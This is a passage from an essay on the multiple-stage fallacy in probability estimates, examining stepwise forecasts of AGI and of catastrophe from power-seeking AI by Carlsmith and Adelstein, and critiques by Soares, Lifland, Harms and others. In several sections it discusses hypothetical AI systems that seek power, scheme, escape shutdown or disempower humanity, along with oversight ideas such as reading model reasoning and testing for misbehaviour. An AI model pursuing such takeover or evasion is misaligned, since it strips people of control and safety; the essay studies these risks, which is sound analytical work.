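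The commenter who made the charge praised the essay, said they had "a strong suspicion" that its central argument committed the fallacy, and quoted the definition. Sanders asked which alternative routes the essay had missed. Another commenter claimed that probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent, which is false by the chain rule. But this commenter did name two stages that seemed closely connected, the running cost of AGI and the growth in chip production. Sanders agreed that they were "massively correlated" and replied that the 46% already accounted for this.

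The AI researcher Richard Ngo also thought the essay was a central example of the fallacy, but he looked for specific mistakes, and Sanders thanked him for doing that instead of "hand-waving". Ngo said that a 30% chance of derailment by war made sense if the best chips still came mainly from Taiwan, but that the essay had already assumed massive growth in chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they were perhaps too anchored to where companies make chips today. But even deleting all five derailment stages would raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

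Ngo's larger objection was that the essay counted events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, a very expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods the field with money. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world on track raised the estimate to about 14%, 35 times the original. Even 1% each gave about 3%. Ngo admitted that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to get back on track, so his percentages may be too generous. Sanders conceded that the essay had given these possibilities no explicit probability and that including them was "very reasonable".

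The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to how the stages were combined. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1/32. But the chance that their sum is above average is 1/2, because a large surplus in one can make up for shortfalls in others. Christiano thought AI development was more like the sum, since better algorithms reduce the computing power that AGI needs, and a more capable AI can manage with worse robots. Careful conditioning doesn't help, because 1/32 is already the correct probability that all five are above average. Sanders answered that the essay did consider a wide range of computing needs. Christiano had by then added a note conceding that this made part of his criticism unfair, though he still wondered what the earlier 60% and 40% were supposed to represent.

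This objection has substance even though it doesn't single out any stage's probability as too low. It identifies what the list leaves out, and it would not apply to a chain such as Silver's delegate race, where a candidate who loses every primary can't make up for it with a good convention speech. Ngo made a related point when he described the first five stages as facets of a single underlying trend, which is a common factor.

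Christiano also wrote that good results in practice from this kind of estimate would outweigh his theoretical doubts, and he asked about the forecasting tournaments in which Sanders had placed highly. Sanders replied that the questions had covered things like solar-cell efficiency and drone deliveries, mostly over months or years, and advised against putting much weight on his results.

Events since 2023 have cast the most doubt on the estimates for the first three stages. Christiano had disputed all three, and so had a commenter named Zach, who thought that the algorithms for AGI probably existed already. Zach also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in three days, and that GPT-4 already wrote text for far less than $25 an hour. As of December 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share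 of their research, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A 40% chance that the algorithms won't arrive by 2043 now looks much too high, and so does a 60% chance that AI won't learn faster than people, at least for work done on a computer. Sanders's harder example was an AI swimming instructor, which can't practise on thousands of children at once, and that kind of learning is still an open problem.

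The 16% for running costs lowered the total the most. It relied on the assumption that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second. Christiano noted that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, and argued that on the essay's assumptions it should be shocking if they could be made to work at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said maybe he and his co-author should update, but found himself "resistant". Current models do skilled work with far less computing power than the essay's figure for the brain, so Christiano seems to have been right about this stage too.

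The other stages are less settled. Companies are still trying out general-purpose robots, and a war or a depression could happen before 2043. Setting the first three stages to 100% and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the estimate from 0.4% to 10.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that getting above 10% would take probabilities that felt unreasonably high.

The commenter with the strong suspicion was therefore probably right that 0.4% was too low, but Christiano and Zach had said where the error was, and their objections could raise the estimate by a factor of 26. The essay is also some evidence about the method, because it reports a product lower than its writers' intuition. Kaufman had asked for this kind of comparison, but nobody can score it until 2043, and people noticed the essay because its answer was so low.

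## A case to judge: Carlsmith's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe

Since 2021, critics have said that Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe commits the multiple-stage fallacy. In April of that year Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, published a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He set out six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get a chance of about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%, so the 5% is no longer his own forecast. Several critics attacked the 5% estimate in different ways, and we can ask what flaw each of them named.

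The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People are able to build APS systems and can afford to | 65% |
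| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
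| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. The last premise is mostly a value judgment, and dropping it would raise the result only to 5.4%. Four of the other five probabilities are between 40% and 65%, the sort of middling values a suspicious reader would look for.

Carlsmith raised the multiple-stage fallacy in the report himself. He thought it was a real worry, but he also thought that refusing to split up a claim is risky, because it can hide how many things the claim depends on. He added an appendix that makes the argument with three premises instead of six, and it again gives about 5%.

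That appendix is a small test of whether the number of stages drove his answer. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is about 61%, and three stages at that average would have given 23%. To get 5% from three stages, he had to average about 37%. So he didn't just assign "a bit more than half" to every stage. But he already knew his first answer when he wrote the shorter version, and he may have chosen numbers to match it.

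### Bensinger's suspicion

Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. When Carlsmith posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bensinger commented that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to him like an awful lot. He thought the world looked like one where catastrophe would come unless something surprising prevented it. He asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the evidence so far had not. His first guess at why their estimates differed so much was the multiple-stage fallacy.

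He acknowledged that he hadn't named a stage. He worried that it might be rude to call a careful analysis "just too wrong" without giving an equally detailed one or examining particular premises. He also gave a good reply to his own argument. Someone can study an urn with balls of seventeen colors for years and still not expect to draw a magenta one. If the colors are equally common, the chance of magenta is about 6%, and that estimate is right even if the ball turns out to be magenta.

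Bensinger did offer a reason why the errors might all go the same way. He thought people in effective altruism tended to publish low numbers for AI risk because high ones sound alarmist. His main example was the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at 1% to 10%. Bensinger had written that year that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of a related bad outcome above 10%.

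If this pressure lowered each of Carlsmith's six probabilities a little, no single one would stand out. But raising each by a tenth of its value would raise their product by about three quarters.

The evidence for this pressure is mixed. Another commenter doubted Bensinger's claim about safety researchers and offered to bet against it. Bensinger later published survey results, and a reader who summarized them put the researchers' typical estimate at about 30%, somewhat below what Bensinger had expected. The same reader noted that the pressure works in both directions, since organizations give low numbers to protect their reputations, while people who are already very worried are more likely to become safety researchers. Carlsmith replied that he had tried to avoid erring either way and that his own range was 0.1% to 40%. Bensinger could be right within a range that wide, but his comment doesn't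 help narrow it.

### Soares's pattern and his numbers

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made the charge in a much longer critique, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which he published with Carlsmith's replies inserted. Part of it rests only on the number of stages. Soares pointed out that six stages at 50% each give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and that Carlsmith's 5% is very close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%. He worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

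This is weak evidence. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, so a careful person who really thought the risk was 2%, 5% or 10% would also have given an estimate between them. Assigning 50% to every premise doesn't produce the geometric mean, either. With Carlsmith's six premises, that gives 1.6%, less than a third of his estimate.

But Soares also gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version: 85% that people can build such systems by 2070, 95% that building safe ones is much harder, and 95% that the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. These multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's estimate for the same three premises was about 5%, roughly fifteen times lower, and a list of three leaves little room to lower the result by adding unnecessary premises.

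Soares argued that AI seemed to have come further since 1970 than it still had to go before people could build such systems. About fifteen years before he wrote, skeptics could name specific things AI couldn't do, such as recognizing images or playing Go, but by then they could mostly name only intangibles. Carlsmith replied that scientists might have made fifty years of excellent progress in neuroscience and still be less than halfway to simulating a human brain, and that AI might be similar.

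AI progress since then has supported Soares's view of this premise, and companies are now trying to build systems of this kind. But setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% and keeping the others the same only raises the estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%. The larger disagreements were about whether people would control the systems and what would happen if they didn't.

Soares thought things could go wrong if making AI safe took longer than the gap between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying an unsafe one, even if the work wasn't extraordinarily difficult. He compared the hope that making AI safe would be easy to a programmer's hope that his code has no bugs. He also expected decisions in that period to be chaotic, with teams deploying systems they knew to be flawed because a rival or a government already had a copy.

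Carlsmith expected people to work for years with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence, and he expected long delays before companies or armies gave those systems important jobs. He thought safety might turn out to be easy, with AI systems simply doing what people trained them to do. He also doubted that deployment would be one irreversible moment, since people could try systems in limited settings and withdraw them when something went wrong.

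The exchange about premises 4 and 5 was the most useful for judging the charge. Soares thought that very few systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, premise 5 is much more likely to be true if premise 4 is. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and wrote that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 "to reflect greater correlation" between the two outcomes.

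This is an ordinary conditioning mistake, and Soares identified where it occurred. If Carlsmith had raised his probability for premise 5 from 40% to 80% to correct it, his estimate would have doubled to about 10%.

The two still disagreed about how the world would react to an AI disaster short of catastrophe. Soares thought governments would fail to learn from it, as he believed they were failing to learn from the coronavirus pandemic by allowing risky research on viruses to continue. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people, countries might ban research or threaten to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but thought it unlikely that one would fall within so narrow a range.

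Soares also objected that catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true, which was part of why he thought the real probability was above 77%. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly had in mind that people might deploy dangerous systems by accident, even if nobody found them attractive. Carlsmith had already considered this route, as well as the possibilities that somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity and that people might get safety wrong even if it were easy.

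He doubted that such scenarios made up more than half of the total risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be only about 10%, so leaving them out can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%.

Soares also tested himself for the fallacy. He guessed that using all six premises would lower his answer, then quickly wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the connections between the stages. This is one person's quick guess, and the two versions divide up the possibilities slightly differently. Still, doubling the number of stages lowered his answer by only about a tenth, because he was willing to give many probabilities close to 100%.

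### Lifland's six numbers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any catastrophe caused by AI, including ones outside the six premises, at about 35% to 40%. His differences from Carlsmith are easy to examine, since he gave the same numbers for premises 1 and 6 and higher numbers for the other four.

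The table compares the three sets of numbers premise by premise. Its last column shows what Carlsmith's total would have been if he had adopted only Soares's number for that premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 85% | 6.7% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% | 11.6% |
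| 4. Great damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 7.5% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 80% | 95% | 12.2% |
| 6. Loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% | |

Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 5. If Carlsmith had used Lifland's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his estimate would have been 19%. With Soares's numbers, it would have been 27%. A critic who wants to show that 5% was too low would therefore gain much more by disputing these two premises than by disputing the others.

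Lifland also objected to framing the question as how a catastrophe might happen, because he thought this leads people to imagine one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. But to be safe, he argued, the world has to reach and maintain a situation in which nobody deploys a system that takes over. He compared this to strategy board games, where good players think about which positions would put them on course to win.

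The difference could be large if there are many developers. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one of them would is about 40%. Lifland thought that people find it hard to take this into account, and that the correct probabilities might be so high that people would feel overconfident writing them down. The example's assumption of independence is unrealistic, since developers copy each other's methods and one developer's accident might make the others more careful. But Lifland said what he thought Carlsmith's readers would overlook and which way it would bias their answers, so others can argue with him about it.

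Carlsmith answered that judging the chance of a good future would also mean considering other dangers, such as people misusing safe AI, which were outside his subject. He agreed that the world has to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that he could have emphasized this more. Lifland acknowledged that his approach might make the project harder, but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable.

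### Carlsmith's defence

Some claims do need several unrelated things to happen. Carlsmith's example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to estimate how likely this is is to split it into parts and multiply their very small probabilities, and nobody would call that a fallacy. Carlsmith thought each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate things it actually depends on, and that a good breakdown captures all of it without adding any.

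So a rule for or against using many stages can't be right. An estimator has to judge where one uncertainty ends and another begins. Carlsmith noticed that even the shark example has a complication. If you did win the lottery shortly before New Year's Day, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and worry more about the shark.

Carlsmith's remedy for common factors was to make them premises. If Trump's chances of the nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, an estimator should ask about that directly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is, and that he then has a 60% chance of being nominated, compared with 1% if he isn't. The total is 6.9%, with 6 points from the case where he is a very effective campaigner and 0.9 points from the case where he wins without being one.

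Carlsmith thought the most plausible common factors for AI were a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how the world responds, and Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". He didn't see why the technical difficulty of making AI safe should have much to do with when people build it. But someone who learns that MIRI was right about either the difficulty or the timing has a reason to trust it about the other. Carlsmith sketched a different argument that uses this link directly, in which one estimates how likely advanced AI is by 2070 and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the danger.

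Soares's six numbers gave 69%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Soares's view is broadly correct gets about 6.9% from that possibility alone, which is more than Carlsmith's whole estimate of 5.1%. To stay at 5.1%, Carlsmith would have to give Soares's view at most about a 7% chance, even if he thought there was no risk on any other view.

Carlsmith disliked putting probabilities on other probabilities, because it isn't clear what it means for a figure like 69% to be "right". The calculation also depends on how seriously a reader takes Soares, which the reader has to judge from the arguments about the premises. But the question is fair to ask anyone who has a low estimate and says he respects the people with high ones.

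Carlsmith also thought his shorter version was hard to accuse of padding. Its three claims are that people will build advanced AI by 2070, that making it safe is a real problem, and that humanity will fail and lose everything. He thought these were importantly separate, and that reasonable people could be unsure about each for unrelated reasons. Soares agreed that three stages were better than six, but thought three were still enough to pull a cautious estimator toward 12.5%.

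In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith had expected his critics to disagree with his probabilities for the premises. He doubted that many would accept those probabilities and object only to multiplying them. Soares and Lifland both disagreed about the premises, as he predicted. Lifland multiplied six probabilities, as Carlsmith had, and got an answer almost six times as high.

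Soares accepted that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had picked the wrong kind for this subject because survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right. If so, assigning middling probabilities to the steps toward catastrophe makes survival look far too likely, unless the estimator is very good at assigning extreme conditional probabilities. Soares saw no evidence of that skill in the report. He thought Carlsmith should compare his chain with an equally conjunctive argument for survival.

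So the lightning example is a good answer to anyone who objects to multiplying stages as such, which Soares wasn't quite doing. It doesn't show that AI catastrophe resembles the lightning and the shark. Those accidents have nothing to do with each other, whereas the same companies and governments would be making the decisions in most of Carlsmith's stages, about the same technology. How strongly this ties the stages together is a question about AI, and Carlsmith and Soares disagreed on it.

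### The 2025 exchange

The charge came up again in 2025 in the comments on a LessWrong post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Shlegeris (2025), *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, argued that people who seek modest changes at AI companies think more carefully than radical campaigners, because they spend their time with well-informed people who can spot a bad argument. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. One of his examples was "Carlsmith's Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate of 5%", which he said included only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, which pursues goals by itself.

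This time Yudkowsky had applied the name to a particular stage and number, so another commenter could check his claim. The commenter replied that it was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems, not the chance that anyone would try, and APS systems are a much narrower category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction "as to these simple facts" and explained that he had been posting from his phone.

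The corrector still thought that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy and that his report was "importantly wrong", because an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems. The corrector was accusing Carlsmith of missing a specific route to takeover.

Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13% chance that people can build APS systems but have no strong incentive to. If catastrophe is as likely in those worlds as in the ones with strong incentives, where his other four premises make it about 10%, the missing route adds about 1.3 percentage points and brings the total to 6.4%. It would add more only if catastrophe were more likely without strong incentives than with them, which would be surprising.

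Premise 2 was therefore a poor choice for showing that the estimate was badly wrong. Even Soares's probability of 100% for that premise raises the total only to 6.4%.

The commenters kept arguing about the 80% anyway. The corrector's figure was 90%. Another commenter couldn't imagine a definition of strong incentives that hadn't already been met, and offered to bet on it, suggesting annual spending of more than $1 billion as the test. The corrector had meant something much larger, and was also allowing for the possibility that AI of some other design would become more competitive before anyone could build APS systems. After more thought, the corrector moved to about 95%, and remarked that Carlsmith had given little indication of what would count as strong incentives. That criticism is fair, and the lack of a clear definition probably caused much of the disagreement about the number.

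Other commenters argued about whether Carlsmith's mistake should have been obvious in 2021. One compared it to a published proof that mathematicians accept until somebody finds a counterexample, and then they discover an error that a careful reader could have seen all along. Another objected that calling something obvious after the event adds no evidence, and that only people who predicted it correctly beforehand deserve credit.

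The comparison with a proof is a good one, but it helps Carlsmith's critics less than it seems to. The mathematicians in the example know from a counterexample that the proof must have a faulty line, and they eventually find it. There is no comparable counterexample to an estimate of what will happen by 2070.

In December, Yudkowsky (2025) repeated the charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he asked readers to challenge his view that bad estimates of AI risk had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He wrote that Carlsmith's report "enacted a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy in order to conclude this risk was ~5%", but he didn't mention the 80% or any other stage. His main subject was how the organization made decisions, so readers wouldn't expect a full review of the six premises. But "in order to" also implies that Carlsmith wanted a low answer, and Yudkowsky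 gave no evidence for that.

One reply noted that nobody yet knows whether such probabilities were bad, because the events haven't happened. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, hadn't simply agreed with Open Philanthropy's reports at the time, but he thought being able to argue "at that level of granularity" was a step forward. Soares had already shown how useful that could be when his objection to the gap between premises 4 and 5 nearly changed Carlsmith's number. Yudkowsky could have repeated that objection in a sentence.

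## A case to judge: the 2.6% estimate and the reply "I already conditioned"

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 2.6%, about half of Carlsmith's old figure. He gave this estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anybody uses methods like today's to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), everyone will die. Adelstein had posted the review by 20 January 2026, when he revised one of its figures. He answered the charge of committing the Multiple-Stage Fallacy before anyone had made it against his estimate.

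He listed five things that could save us and estimated the chance that each one would, assuming that everything above it on the list had failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them ("alignment by default") | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that align them | 70% | 8.1% |
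| AI does something alarming first, and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, where the 0.8 is one minus the 20% he gave the last item. Before 20 January he had given it 30%, which made the total 2.3%. He lowered it after learning that an ordinary computer could probably run an advanced AI model.

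Adelstein thought 2.6% was an insane level of risk, higher than a reader's chance of dying in a car accident. He used the stages mainly to argue that near-certainty of catastrophe is unjustified, since even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages gives only a 59% chance of catastrophe. Reaching 90% overall would require an average of about 98% per stage.

### The defence in advance

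Adelstein granted that listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, but he didn't think this disqualified every stepwise estimate. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget to multiply the probabilities of its parts. He also said he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages".

The first two points are correct, but anyone with a stepwise estimate could make them, even with terrible numbers. The third is a claim about his own numbers, and he supported it by comparing them with Silver's. He wrote that a Trump who had cleared three stages would very probably clear the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no warning still wouldn't be guaranteed to kill everyone.

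That comparison mostly defends the last item on his list, but deleting that item would raise the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.2%. The third item needed more defence, because there he assumes that ordinary training has already failed to align AI and still gives researchers a 70% chance of aligning it some other way. His only comment on this was that alignment "still seems reasonably likely".

### Harms on the outside view

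Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied between 20 January and 10 February 2026 in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He argued that the estimate contained all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky had named. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and that Adelstein was "not obviously committing the most obvious sins". But he wrote that telling yourself you are conditioning "does not mean you are clear of the danger".

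This is true, and Kaufman's critics had said much the same about his cryonics footnote. But it is also true of people who have conditioned perfectly, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether Adelstein did.

Harms next objected to a remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves a lot of uncertainty about many of the steps. The outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its details. Harms imagined somebody estimating, year by year, the chance that humanity survives a century of superintelligence. This person has no particular ideas about 2093 and says that 99% feels reasonable. Multiplying 99% over a hundred years gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

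The example is good partly because it makes the same mistake in the pessimistic direction. If the chance of survival is 99.9% a year, the chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to under 10%, and nobody has an outside view of 2093 precise enough to choose between those figures. The person has also failed to condition on surviving the earlier years. A world that has already lived with superintelligence for 67 years has probably worked out how to do it safely, so its chance of getting through the next year should be much better than at the start.

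It is less clear how much of this applies to Adelstein, who had five stages and gave several paragraphs of reasons for each. He made the remark while explaining why he hadn't moved further toward people he respected who had higher estimates, such as Lifland at about one in three. He had noticed that even a small chance of their being right would raise a low estimate a good deal, which is the difficulty Soares's 69% posed for Carlsmith. He answered that uncertainty at each step would still leave him with a low number. So he was using the method to discount people who disagreed with its result, and it is reasonable to object to that. But Harms didn't say which of the five figures had come from the outside view, so Adelstein can't tell from this objection what to change.

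### Double counting

The best objection in Harms's reply is about the evidence Adelstein gave for his two alignment stages. At the first, Adelstein argued that ordinary training pushes AI toward behavior people like, that companies can train it in many environments, and that existing models seem friendly. He also noted that the reasoning that models write out before answering doesn't show them planning to take over. The next stage assumes that all of this wasn't enough. His reasons to expect that researchers would succeed anyway included steering AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding some behaviors and penalizing others), training it in many environments, and reading its written reasoning.

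Harms pointed out that steering drives through reinforcement learning can't be a reason for optimism at this stage, because anyone who has reached it already knows that the steering didn't work. He called this "a classic violation" of the multiple-stage fallacy. The estimator makes a conditioning mistake by using the same evidence twice, once to argue that the first safeguard will hold and again to argue that the second will hold if the first fails.

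Some items on Adelstein's list do go at least somewhat beyond ordinary training, namely tools for seeing what a model is thinking, AI lie detectors, and tests that give a model fake opportunities to misbehave. Harms replied that catching an AI scheming does not fix it. The discovery might frighten people into stopping, but Adelstein had already counted that possibility in the stages where people never build superintelligence and where they shut it down after a warning.

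The newest evidence on the list was that AI itself could do much of the alignment research. Adelstein thought that for some years AI would be clever enough to help but not yet dangerous, and that people could check its work. Harms answered that nobody could trust work from an unaligned AI, and that checking most of it wouldn't be enough, just as understanding 90% of a proof doesn't make the theorem 90% likely to be true. This is an ordinary technical disagreement, and Adelstein is entitled to count the point because he hadn't already used it.

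To see how much the failure of ordinary training should matter, suppose that in two worlds out of three alignment is easy, and both ordinary training and better methods work 95% of the time. In the third it is hard, and ordinary training works 20% of the time and better methods 30%. Ordinary training then works in 70% of all worlds, which is Adelstein's figure, and better methods in 73%. But if ordinary training has failed, the world is probably a hard one, and the chance that better methods work drops to 37%. I made these numbers up, but they show that somebody can start with 73%, sincerely say the figure is conditional, and be off by a factor of two.

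### Merging the two alignment stages

Harms also asked why alignment by default should be a separate stage. He suggested including ordinary training in the list of techniques and raising the combined stage's chance of success to 91%.

That is the right figure for a merged stage on Adelstein's numbers, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. But the product is then 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.4 × 0.8, which is still 2.6%. Merging the stages doesn't change the estimate, so having too many stages can't be what is wrong with it. If 2.6% is too low, it is because the evidence doesn't support one of the two 70% figures, or doesn't support both together.

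Merging can still be useful as a test. Someone who finds 70% and 70% modest might hesitate to say there is a 91% chance that people will align superintelligence in time and use the solution wherever it matters. If he hesitates, he should look again at the two figures, although he might also decide that 91% is fine.

The table shows how much the double counting matters. Its rows lower the chance that better methods work given that ordinary training has failed, and the last column also lowers the chance that people shut AI down after a warning, from 60% to 33%.

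| Chance that better methods work | Catastrophe, with shutdown at 60% | Catastrophe, with shutdown at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (Adelstein) | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 11.6% |

If better methods have a 40% chance of working, close to the figure in the invented example, the estimate doubles. At 20%, it rises by a factor of 2.7. Even if they had no chance, the total with shutdown at 60% would be only 8.6%, because the other four figures limit it. The double counting is a real fault and may have cut the estimate by half or more, but correcting it leaves Adelstein far from Yudkowsky and Soares.

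Harms's preferred version has two stages: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might be fine. He also thought that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it is "either overconfident or uninformed". Adelstein's figures imply a 2.9% chance. Changing the second alignment figure to 40% would raise that to 5.8%, above Harms's threshold.

Moving the warnings out of the second stage would also get Adelstein over it. Harms counted a shutdown after a warning among the ways we might not build superintelligence, and thought that safety gained by stopping supports the book's case for a ban. If nobody could stop after a warning, Adelstein's remaining figures would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, once somebody builds superintelligence. His 2.6% therefore depends quite heavily on people doing something like what the book recommends.

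### The warning that stops everything

Harms disputed the 60% figure for that shutdown. He wrote that for a warning to save us, AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own remark that five stages at 80% each multiply to about one in three.

He was teasing, but he named a stage and listed what the estimator may have overlooked. The objection also uses the method Harms had just been criticizing. A commenter under Harms's post replied with De Morgan's laws, the rules of logic under which the opposite of "A and B" is "not A or not B". If catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, then safety needs only one of them to go right, and catastrophe and safety can't both be improbable.

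The commenter is right about catastrophe and safety as a whole. But that doesn't justify the 60%, because one way of being saved can require several things to happen, and this one plainly does. The estimate depends on how closely those things are connected. If AI has tried to seize a city, people will almost certainly notice, and stopping it will be easier if it is still fairly weak. Conditional probabilities of 95%, 95%, 80%, 90% and 90% multiply to 58%, close to Adelstein's figure. Somebody who doubts that governments would cooperate could put 30% on the third step and get 22%.

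Harms doubted it, and thought governments would more likely take over the research and race one another. Adelstein cited the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl as a precedent, and Harms replied, with some sarcasm, that nuclear plants are still running and countries are still building new ones. When Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, Adelstein suggested an AI's first murder or long-running criminal enterprise. That seems a low threshold for a permanent worldwide ban. Later in the review, Adelstein called the odds of a shutdown roughly a coin flip, and using 50% instead of 60% would raise his total to 3.2%.

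### Routes the five stages leave out

Harms listed several other ways that superintelligence could end in catastrophe. The first was misuse, where AI does what its owners want and they want something terrible. Adelstein had already given this and other non-misalignment risks a separate probability of about 8%. Adding that to his 2.6% for misalignment gives a little over 10% for AI catastrophe of every kind. Harms acknowledged the 8%, and admitted in a footnote that it was a bit slippery to defend a book about AI with strange goals by pointing to bioterrorists.

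Another route is harder to answer. In Harms's paraphrase of the alignment stages, which Adelstein accepted, alignment by default means that "the large majority" of powerful AIs are aligned. If attacking is much easier than defending, a single rogue AI could still hold humanity hostage with, for example, an engineered microbe. Harms also mentioned gradual loss of control, where people hand over more and more to AI to keep up with their competitors, without any AI needing to attack anyone.

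Both of these can happen after alignment has succeeded, in worlds where the five-stage calculation includes no risk. On Adelstein's figures, alignment succeeds in 82% of all worlds, so a 3% chance of catastrophe in those worlds would add about 2.5 percentage points and nearly double his estimate. Harms didn't propose a figure, but even a small one would raise the estimate substantially because it applies to so many worlds.

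His last addition was "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody has thought of. These surely exist, but so do safeguards nobody has thought of, and the remark could be made about any forecast.

### Corrections and replies

A LessWrong commenter called 1a3orn corrected Harms's reading of "RLHF". The term stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Harms had taken alignment by default to depend on this method, and he argued at length that it teaches AI to flatter people and that companies might hardly use it for superintelligence. 1a3orn answered that Adelstein had been using "RLHF" as shorthand for present-day methods in general, so a critic should attack the best of those. Harms confirmed this with Adelstein and added a correction to his post. In the copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum,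 he had written that much of the section might "fall flat" if 1a3orn was right. Another commenter thought Adelstein hadn't used the word consistently and that Harms's reading had been fair.

The correction weakens Harms's case against the first 70% but strengthens his case against the second. If alignment by default already includes everything companies now do, then training in many environments, testing for misbehavior and reading models' reasoning all belong to the stage that has failed. The next stage then has less to rely on, mainly methods nobody has invented yet.

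Other readers questioned Harms's description of Adelstein as extreme. One pointed out that the median expert in a large 2024 survey put the risk at 5%, and that expert forecasters put it below 1%. Harms answered that 2.6% is still about half of 5%, but a factor of two is not very extreme. Another reader objected to treating any probability near zero as a confident claim. Giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election is wildly overconfident, even though 55% is near the middle of the range. Harms agreed this was a good point and said he would ask Adelstein what he had meant by confidence.

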